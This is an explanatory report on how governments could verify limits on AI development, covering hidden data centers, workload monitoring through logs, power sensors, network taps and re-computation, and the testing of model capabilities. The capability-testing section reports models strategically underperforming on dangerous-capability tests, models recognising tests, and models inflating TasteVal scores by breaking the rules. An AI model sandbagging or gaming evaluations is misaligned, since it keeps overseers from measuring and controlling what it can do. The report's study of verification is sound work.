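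Distributed training is a more serious problem because it could make large hidden sites unnecessary. Computers that train one model have to exchange updates constantly, which used to require them to be close together. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If 100,000 H100s were split evenly among twenty sites, each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 7 MW, which is below the size at which Clymer's software was reliable.

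Splitting the cluster also gives the verifier twenty sites to find instead of one. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery, and those chances were independent, the verifier would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 2% each, that would fall to 33%. The chances would probably not be independent, because a state that had worked out how to hide one site would build the others to the same design. On the other hand, twenty sites need more builders, guards and technicians than one, and they must exchange data throughout the run. A single discovery could also lead to the rest through shared suppliers or network links. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite searches more than it weakens human sources.

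The dispute is partly about which violation the verifier needs to catch. A gigawatt site would be very hard to hide from a rival with good satellites, but a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s might well go undetected. The damage from such a cluster would depend on what a developer could do with so few chips. Better algorithms would increase that damage without making the building easier to see.

The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". This is one of 23 recommendations in its response to the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees called for tools to pace development. Agencies could begin before any agreement exists and without China's consent. They could use satellites, intercepted communications and informants, but aircraft would need access to Chinese airspace.

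Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence is difficult for third parties to check. An agency that learned of a site from an informant might be unable to show its evidence without exposing the informant. Finding proof that it can publish can take a long time, as the years between the discovery and the exposure of Fordow suggest.

Nobody has published a measurement of how well any of these methods finds a deliberately hidden AI cluster. A government could test this on its own territory by having one agency conceal a few clusters of different sizes among ordinary industrial sites and another search for them using only the methods available against a foreign state. It could then record how many clusters the second agency found, how long each took to find, and how many harmless buildings the agency flagged.

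## Checking what declared data centers compute

A verifier may know a data center's address and the serial number of every chip in it without knowing whether the chips are training a forbidden model or doing inference, which means running a finished model to produce output, such as answers to customers' questions. Both jobs use the same machines, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software.

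Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two goals. Inference-only verification checks that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which would support a pause on training. Training verification lets some training continue and checks that it follows agreed rules, such as a FLOP ceiling. Training verification is probably harder, and the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would leave it for later. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, because parties that could verify only inference would have to ban all training at monitored sites, including small runs that neither side objects to.

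### How training and inference differ

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync. They compute for a few seconds, exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls together, day and night, for weeks. Chips serving customers handle separate requests, and their total load follows the users' working day.

Traffic between chips differs more between training and serving customers. During training, each group of chips uses its share of the data to compute a correction to the model, and the groups must combine their corrections before they continue. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one correction takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Chips that serve customers also exchange data, but mostly within the group that holds one copy of the model, because each customer's question can be answered independently of the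 others.

A data center serving customers constantly receives questions and sends answers, so it exchanges more traffic with the outside than one training a model. A training run needs little outside contact once its data has arrived.

These differences become less clear when a model learns from its own output. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the attempts is inference, and its power readings may look just like those from serving customers. The training step that follows can use far less compute and could take place in another building. A developer can also save the answers a model gave customers and train the next model on them. The verifier therefore has to know where the output goes as well as what kind of computation produced it.

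Several methods could help, and they differ widely in speed and in how much they expose:

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier learns | Readiness in late 2026 | Time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs checked by an auditor | How much compute went to each use | Job records, seen by the auditor | Could start with existing software | Two weeks or more |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That training across the groups would be very slow | How the site is cabled | Simple parts, uncertain effect | Seconds on a metered link; the next inspection for a hidden cable |
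| Sensors on power cables | That a chip is not doing its declared kind of work | Power use over time | Laboratory test | Seconds |
| Network recorders | That nobody altered the traffic records later | Fingerprints of the traffic | Pilot on one rack | None without a further check |
| Re-running a random sample | That the declared model produced the recorded output | Pass or fail | Pilot on one rack | Hours to weeks, depending on the sample |
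| Attestation by the chip | Which software the chip loaded | A signed statement | Common in commercial chips, but rivals don't trust it | Minutes |

### Company logs and a report every two weeks

Checks based on company logs need the least new equipment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. The aim is to slow AI development by moving compute out of research that makes models more capable. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing development needs such reports, unless it shuts the chips off altogether. Without them, a company could break almost any rule using the compute that nobody monitors.

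The company first logs every job, with its owner, the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the log also lists the code, the datasets and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it lists the model, the amount of text and whether the output is later used in training. This last entry addresses the problem of models learning from their own output.

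The company then converts the hours into a common unit such as H100e and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI classifiers and human reviewers. Work counts as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen concede that nobody can draw this line crisply. They illustrate the result with two example allocations:

| Use of compute | Without slowing | With slowing |
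|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service whose output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category. The projects would be chosen at random, with probability proportional to their size. Suppose a company with a million H100e reports 110,000 in that category, and 10,000 of them are secretly doing capabilities research. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covers the mislabeled work. But the company writes the descriptions, so the auditor would have to check them against the code.

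Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown if companies have a strong incentive to cheat. Some of the errors that worry them most, such as misclassified research or work done on someone else's chips, could occur without anyone meaning to deceive. They argue that additional measures would let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have a strong incentive to cheat.

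For a company with a million H100e, 6% of total compute is 60,000 H100e. That is enough to complete the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the example above in about 17 days, or 22 such runs in a year. A run ten times as large would take about five and a half months.

Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on the limit. In the AI Futures Project blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. A company with a million H100e could then use 150,000 for capabilities work. If it secretly used another 60,000, it would exceed the cap by 40%, but its total of 210,000 would still be far below the 660,000 it would use in the example without a slowdown. A 6% error would therefore leave most of the slowdown intact. The same error would be far too large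 for a ban on unlicensed training runs, because a company could complete an entire forbidden run with the hidden compute.

A report every two weeks is also slow for enforcing such a ban. A violation that begins on the first day of a reporting period cannot appear in the figures for 14 days. If the breakout time is 17 days, that leaves a lead time of 3 days, before counting the time the audit takes.

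Auditors could save time by checking the largest jobs first, an approach that AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests for government inspectors. This gives operators a reason to split their jobs up. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect jobs that a customer had split or altered to avoid regulation. Their finding is less helpful when the cloud company or its government wants to cheat.

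### Power sensors and limits on connections

A sensor on a chip's power cable can test the company's account without using its logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a coil around the supply cable of a GPU, the type of chip used for AI, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference. The model flags anything that looks different from that work, so it needs no examples of forbidden work or of attempts to disguise it.

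The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short recording segments that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false alarm rate would be a problem in a large data center. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than 1,100 an hour. The real rate could be several times higher or lower, since the estimate is based on a single alarm. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when, say, 100 chips raise one in the same minute. If false alarms were independent, only about 19 chips would raise one in an average minute, whereas a large training run would set off thousands. But a software update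 could change the current in every chip at once and set off the alarms together.

The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When idle time was left out of the recording, the failure was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, and probably repeat it whenever the operator changed its chips or software. The current also can't show where a model's output goes, so generating attempts for reinforcement learning may well pass as ordinary inference.

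Limiting the connections between racks of chips would slow forbidden training even if no one detected it. *Plan A* proposes removing the fast network that links the racks, leaving only the slower links that carry questions and answers. Suppose inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second. A token, the word fragment that models read and write, takes about four bytes, so the rack could still send 2.5 million tokens a second. But a one-terabyte correction would take 28 hours to send, and a training run with 10,000 corrections would spend 32 years on communication.

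Newer training methods would make the delay much shorter. Google DeepMind has reportedly managed with a hundredth of the usual traffic, which would cut the 32 years to about four months. A tighter limit would restore the delay but also interfere with permitted services, especially those that handle video. Connection limits are therefore most useful alongside other checks, and inspectors would still have to look for undeclared cables.

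### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for two rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that favors halting advanced AI development. The procedure has five steps:

1. A splitter in the network cable copies all traffic entering or leaving a group of servers to a small recording device, known as a network tap.
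2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from it. Only the hashes leave the building, and both sides keep them.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of which job each part belongs to.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching traffic to an isolated room on the site.
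5. In that room, each side's own computers compare the traffic with the hashes, run the declared model again on the recorded input and check whether the same output appears. They also check that the model is on the permitted list. A result leaves the room only if both sides' computers agree.

The operator cannot substitute harmless records afterward, because their hashes would not match the original ones. The verifier can also re-examine old traffic with better software, so an operator that cheats would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

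How quickly the verifier finds a false job depends on how many jobs it checks, and the calculation is the same as for missing chips. At 100 checks a day, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding a false job within three days if 1% of jobs are false, and within a month if 0.1% are. A small sample can deter a large fraud because an operator that needs to stay hidden has to avoid detection every time.

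A re-run can also fail to match even when the operator is honest. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are, and the resulting rounding differences can change a word in the output. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of a model's intermediate calculations that tolerates small differences. In tests on several types of chip, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The method is meant for customers checking whether they received the model they paid for, and a state would probably try much harder than a cloud company to defeat it.

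Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day. At five million checks a day, a false mismatch rate of one in a million would produce five false alarms. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for common faults beforehand and to agree on a procedure that concludes whether each mismatch came from error or malice. Without such a procedure, a side that cheats could blame every discovery on a malfunction, or false accusations could end the agreement.

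Re-running a job proves the declared work took place, but the same chips may also have done other work. Baker and colleagues would therefore compare all declared work with the total the site could have done, estimated with power meters and other sensors. If the 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples run at 44% of full speed instead of 40%, and the verifier cannot tell the difference, the operator has hidden compute equal to 1,000 of those chips running at 40%. One research problem the paper lists is estimating the best speed a given job could reach.

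If a developer trains a model at another site, hidden work in a declared data center is useful only if the results can leave the building. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes making re-computation so exact that less than 0.01% of a site's output capacity could carry undeclared data. That would stop a developer from secretly collecting a model's attempts at tasks and training on them elsewhere. The essay estimates that such measures might take a year to put in place, and that developers would need at least another year to find training methods that work around them, unless AI greatly accelerated their research.

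### Attestation and mathematical proof

Features built into a chip could also help verify what it computes. In attestation, the chip hashes the software it loads at startup and signs the hash with its secret key. The verifier then compares the signed hash with a list of approved software. Many commercial chips already have some version of this feature, because it protects customers from hackers. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, since nothing outside the chip can observe its work as closely.

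Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to research on chips that both rivals can trust. Researchers have built malicious circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, the only parts that both sides must trust are optical components without computing logic, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibers.

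The objection is strongest between the United States and China. American inspectors would have to trust what a Huawei chip reports about itself, and Chinese operators would have to trust that an Nvidia chip contains no back door. Attestation could still work well within one country, or between allies that buy from the same supplier.

With cryptographic proof, inspectors don't have to trust the chip. The operator publishes a commitment to a particular model, which works like a sealed envelope, and later proves mathematically that this model produced a given answer. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the model. Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to be practical. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported in February that the best such methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

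In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced a faster system called FlashProve and listed verifying limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. Even slow proofs are practical if the verifier requests them for only a random sample of answers. If a proof takes 5,000 times as much computation as the answer, proving one answer in a million adds 0.5% to the total computation. But a proof covers only the answers that the operator submits, so the verifier still needs network taps or power sensors to detect undeclared work.

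### Six layers and several timetables

Besides the whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence described above, the six layers of Baker and colleagues include three technical ones:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- power meters and similar sensors, combined with re-running of declared work

Each layer, once complete, is meant to verify compliance alone, so that the system still works if one fails. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It has to establish that declared work is what the operator claims and follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centers exist. Based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, the paper outlines a plausible answer to every obstacle it identifies. According to the paper, however, a determined state could probably get around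 the three technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal things that sensors miss. For example, an engineer may know that a job labeled as safety research is meant to produce a more capable model, which a power meter can't show.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that operators install devices used only to collect evidence for verification, and that the parties build a data center that each side has checked. Computers there would analyze the evidence and release only the agreed conclusion. The Oxford-led group assumed difficult conditions, including that training works efficiently across many small sites and that states use AI for their most secret work. It judged that states could not verify rules on data center computation in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious effort.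 Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then, because the weapons move around and armies don't want to let a rival inspect them.

The five-year estimate is much longer than the one year in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, partly because it covers detailed rules that must survive a capable state's efforts to evade them, rather than a few measures that make training impractical for a while. Cankaya's design goal is shorter still, calling for equipment that inspectors can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that engineers can meet this goal.

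*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a December 2026 post by David (in Somerville), argues that because verification tools are unfinished, a treaty that paused training today would probably require shutting data centers down, with satellites and inspectors to confirm it. A shutdown is fairly easy to verify, because the power use of a 14 MW site falls to almost nothing, but it would end the services that customers depend on. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. Workload verification therefore helps more by making an agreement less disruptive than by making one possible.

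Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, groups the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Audited company logs seem to belong under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and taps and chip features under infrastructure. According to the paper, the tools vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

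The physical prototypes are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. This is a better test than a developer's own demonstration because the attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including the failures. But a few racks cannot show how often false alarms would occur among 100,000 chips.

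The field is also growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on confidential computing, re-computation, sensors and proofs, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*.

### Transparency against security

Each of these methods reveals something about the inspected country. According to Daley, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. If the necessary access reveals more than the rival can tolerate, the two cannot agree, even if both want the limit.

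The severity of the problem depends on the technology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so satellites can count silos without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector must enter a factory full of legitimate trade secrets to find out which. Daley places AI data centers between these cases. Their buildings and power lines are easy to observe, but the chips inside may serve customers, a laboratory's most valuable research and an intelligence agency in the same week. An inspector who measured how busy those chips were could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize compute and where its bottlenecks are.

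Daley argues that better monitoring can leave the two sides with fewer arrangements that both would accept, even though a verifier could learn more from less access. Software that detects a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also extract secrets from that data. An analyst might use a series of simple compliance reports to work out how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially by combining them with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could infer from the stored data with the software of ten years from now. It therefore offers less data, which starts the cycle of doubt and new demands for access described earlier.

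The main reply is to separate evidence of compliance from secret information, a property Daley calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need. Cankaya's system is meant to allow this by keeping the traffic on site and giving the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. Harack and colleagues' mutually checked data center has the same purpose. If the verifier receives only "pass" or "fail", better software can extract little more from the answer, which weakens the cycle Daley describes.

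Cankaya notes that a verifier could still make its device cause a fault to leak one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. One such fault a day would leak 365 bits a year. That is far less than the trillions of bits in a large model, but it could reveal which days a site does military work. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if there are more.

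Daley regards it as conjecture that such filtering would work against a hostile state. Research on minimal disclosure has so far measured and reduced leakage in six verification tasks, all much narrower than monitoring a national system of data centers. The filter also wouldn't limit what satellites and spies collect, so a government worried about espionage has to ask how much the monitors would add to what its rival already knows.

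## Checking what AI models can do

A verifier can use chip counts, satellite images and power meters to estimate how large a training run could be. But governments mostly worry about what the resulting model can do. A ceiling on training compute limits this only indirectly, and less each year, so a verifier also needs some way to test the models themselves.

### Why a compute ceiling wears out

A compute ceiling weakens over time because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a model trained at the ceiling can have abilities that would originally have needed 2^(*t*/*h*) times as much compute. With a halving time of eight months, the factor after two years is 2³, or 8.

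The eight-month figure, or a 2.83-fold reduction each year, is a 2024 estimate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, the main one for the compute needed to run a model, and got a halving time of about nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

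Some estimates are much higher. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. The highest of these estimates is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the smallest training run that reaches each level of ability, then averages the trends using the author's subjective weights.

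The table applies these rates to the run in the earlier examples, which keeps 10,000 H100s busy for 100 days. The last column gives the number of H100s that could produce an equally able model in 100 days two years later:

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Halving time | Growth in what a fixed ceiling admits after two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 4 times | 2,500 |
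| 2.83-fold | 8 months | 8 times | 1,250 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 36 times | 280 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 100 times | 100 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 3,600 times | 3 |

Even at the eight-month rate, the hidden cluster would need only 1,250 chips, far below the size at which satellites reliably find data centers. If the cheater keeps all 10,000 chips, the run takes 12.5 days instead of 100, so breakout time falls by nearly three months. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers must monitor increasing amounts of compute or start with very broad monitoring. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that the parties would probably need to restrict research on more efficient training. Inspectors could interview the fairly small group of people able to advance the frontier, but interviews would be much less useful once AI systems did the research.

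None of these rates is well established. Epoch AI found published ranges running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The ranges are this wide because developers rarely disclose their training compute and few benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) stay useful for long.

The past rate may also be a poor guide to progress under a ceiling, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the parties stopped runs from growing, they would lose the part of the gain that comes from scale, a point that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* develops. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and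 the estimates up to 10²³ FLOP are extrapolated from them.

Catching up is also easier than going first. A developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the smaller model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the compute. Distillation requires an existing stronger model, so a ceiling that stopped everyone from reaching a new ability would stay effective longer than one meant to stop an existing ability from spreading. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) is consistent with this, attributing progress at the frontier mainly to larger training runs and finding that better technique has its largest effects below the frontier.

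### Ability added after training

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it is used. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, with the earlier GPT-4o. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Training models to reason this way probably added less than 20% to their training compute. Measuring total training compute to enforce a ceiling would therefore have shown a small increase and missed most of the gain in capability.

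The gain was around tenfold across several models and benchmarks, though individual estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold. Extra training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each was worth a factor of about three if their effects multiply. The gain was large in mathematics and close to zero on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

To limit how long models think, the parties would also have to limit large inference jobs, which would mean monitoring the same chips that serve customers.

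### What a capability test measures

A capability test gives a model tasks and compares its results with a reference, usually human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

Other tests are closer to the abilities that an agreement might restrict. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. Each model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them on one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing. The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert on a task needs 20 hours to reach a result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude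 Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

A test score can serve as a warning only if someone has set a threshold for it. Developers usually start with a harm, decide what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely, and choose tasks as proxies for that ability. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with novel kinds. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold ("System Card: Claude Opus 5.5", Anthropic, September 2026).

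A threshold could instead start from the amount of risk that society will accept, but this would require data on how often a given ability leads to harm, and little exists. Two governments would also have to agree on the tasks. If they published the tasks, developers could train models to pass or fail them. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret because a model that had seen the solutions would score too high.

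### Why a score is a lower bound

A good score shows that a model can do something, but a poor one may only mean that the testers failed to draw the ability out. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard test setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

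OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later saw a similar effect. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Scores on the standard setup also ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. An inspector who tested the model only at low effort would have missed most of its ability.

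Refusals can hide ability too. Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model refused one of the eight tasks in TasteVal, and Jaffe and Sherburn counted the refusals as missing data instead of failures. A verifier should do the same, because someone who has the model's files may be able to train it to stop refusing.

Models that recognize a test are a harder problem, because they may deliberately do badly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, cite experiments by the safety lab Apollo Research in which models strategically underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares such behavior to malware that stays inactive until it has left the analyst's isolated test machine. More capable models are presumably better at spotting tests, so the error could be largest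 for the models that matter most, and scores might even fall as the danger rises.

A developer bound by an arms control agreement might cheat by training a model to fail the inspectors' tests, or by handing over a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors could detect a substituted model by comparing the hash of the tested files with the hash of the model running in the data center, but this wouldn't reveal whether the model had been trained to fail. They would have a better chance of finding hidden abilities if they could retrain the model, which requires much deeper access than asking it questions.

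Scores can also be too high. After each TasteVal run, an AI auditor looked for results that a model got by breaking the rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed the flagged ones by hand. A third of the invalid results came from training on data reserved for checking. A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only after someone has removed invalid results like these.

### How coverage and frequency affect the delay

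Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how late such tests raise the alarm. They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale, *y*. An AI system's true level at a given time is *y*ₜ, and the level that matters for policy is *y*\*. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected danger. How well the tests cover each part of the scale is the detection rate, *r*(*y*). Once the true level has passed the threshold, the chance that the tests have noticed is:

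P = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ

If the detection rate is a constant, *k*, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). This is zero at the threshold and rises as the system moves beyond it, so even good tests detect the crossing somewhat late.

In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and AI systems advance by one unit per step. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. The average delay is 0.5 steps at the higher rate and 1.5 steps at the lower rate, where the tests also miss the crossing altogether in just under 10% of cases.

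Gaps in coverage reduce detection more. Suppose the testers have few tests above level 6, and the detection rate there falls to 0.1. The stronger set of tests still catches the crossing about 90% of the time because it covers the range just past the threshold well, but the weaker set now misses it 40% of the time. If the threshold lies in the range with few tests, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Tests concentrated near and just above the threshold give the best chance of an alarm, but a tester with no tests lower on the scale would not see the danger approaching and might cut the budget too early.

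The formula has no term for how often testing happens, because it assumes that testers examine every advance. Bova and colleagues warn that testing fewer intermediate systems makes sudden surprises more likely. The model also assumes no false alarms and puts every danger on one scale. Nobody has yet measured *r*(*y*) for a real set of tests. The model is useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget, but it cannot predict an actual delay.

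### How often to test

AI models have recently gained abilities faster than a yearly inspection could track. In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, all of which people could solve. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

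Jaffe and Sherburn estimate how fast an ability of more direct concern is growing. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months).

A verifier can convert a doubling time into a testing interval. Suppose the alarm threshold lies at 1/*m* of the level that the parties consider dangerous, and the ability doubles every *d* months. Growth from one level to the other takes *d* × log₂ *m* months. In the worst case the model crosses the threshold just after a test, so the interval between tests, *T*, has to satisfy:

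*T* ≤ *d* × log₂ *m* − *A*

Here *A* is the time needed to run the test, confirm the result and act. With the alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level and three months for *A*, the intervals are:

| Doubling time | Time from alarm threshold to danger | Longest interval between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 28 months | 25 months |
| 5.0 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 3.0 months | 6 months | 3 months |
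| 1.7 months | 3.4 months | 12 days |

A testing schedule that was adequate in 2025 could therefore be far too slow now. For comparison, Tadepalli reports that, in measurements by the evaluation nonprofit METR, the length of task that models can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. That rate would allow five and a half months between tests.

These intervals assume that a test always detects a crossing. If one step in Bova and colleagues' example equals one doubling, the weaker tests detect it 1.5 doublings late on average. At three months per doubling, that delay uses up four and a half of the six months and leaves too little time to act, even if the tests run every day. With the stronger tests, the delay is a month and a half, and the verifier can wait another month and a half between tests. Spending on better coverage would therefore help more in this example than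 spending on more frequent testing.

The three-month figure depends on what Jaffe and Sherburn chose to measure. If compute use is ignored, the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Which trend matters depends on the danger. A government worried about faster AI research should watch compute efficiency, because experiments use scarce chips.

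Testing on a fixed schedule also works badly when a single new model brings a large gain in ability. A verifier with a 50% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 that tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September would have seen scores of 7.8% and then 62.7%, with no model in between. Inspectors would do better to test versions saved during training, after each set amount of additional compute. Bova and colleagues suggest requiring developers to scale up in small steps when systems approach a threshold. Testing during training is especially important because, as Barnett notes, a finished model can run on a few chips even if it took 10,000 to 100,000 to train.

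### Access before and after release

Most outside testers see a model only when its developer lets them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026), the arrangement became less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good the tests are, and a foreign government would have no reason to rely on them.

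Thirty days is enough for many automated tests but short for tests that involve people in a laboratory. The larger problem is that the period ends at public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them, and that companies may use some of them internally without ever releasing them. If a company starts using a model for its own research four months before release, and the government gets it 30 days before release, testing starts about three months after the first use. The government would not get to test a model that the company never releases.

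Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. They recommend that companies describe a system's abilities and safety tests to government agencies before staff begin using it. A verifier would still need to know that the system existed. Audited compute records could help, because heavy use of an undeclared model would show up as inference that the declared models don't account for.

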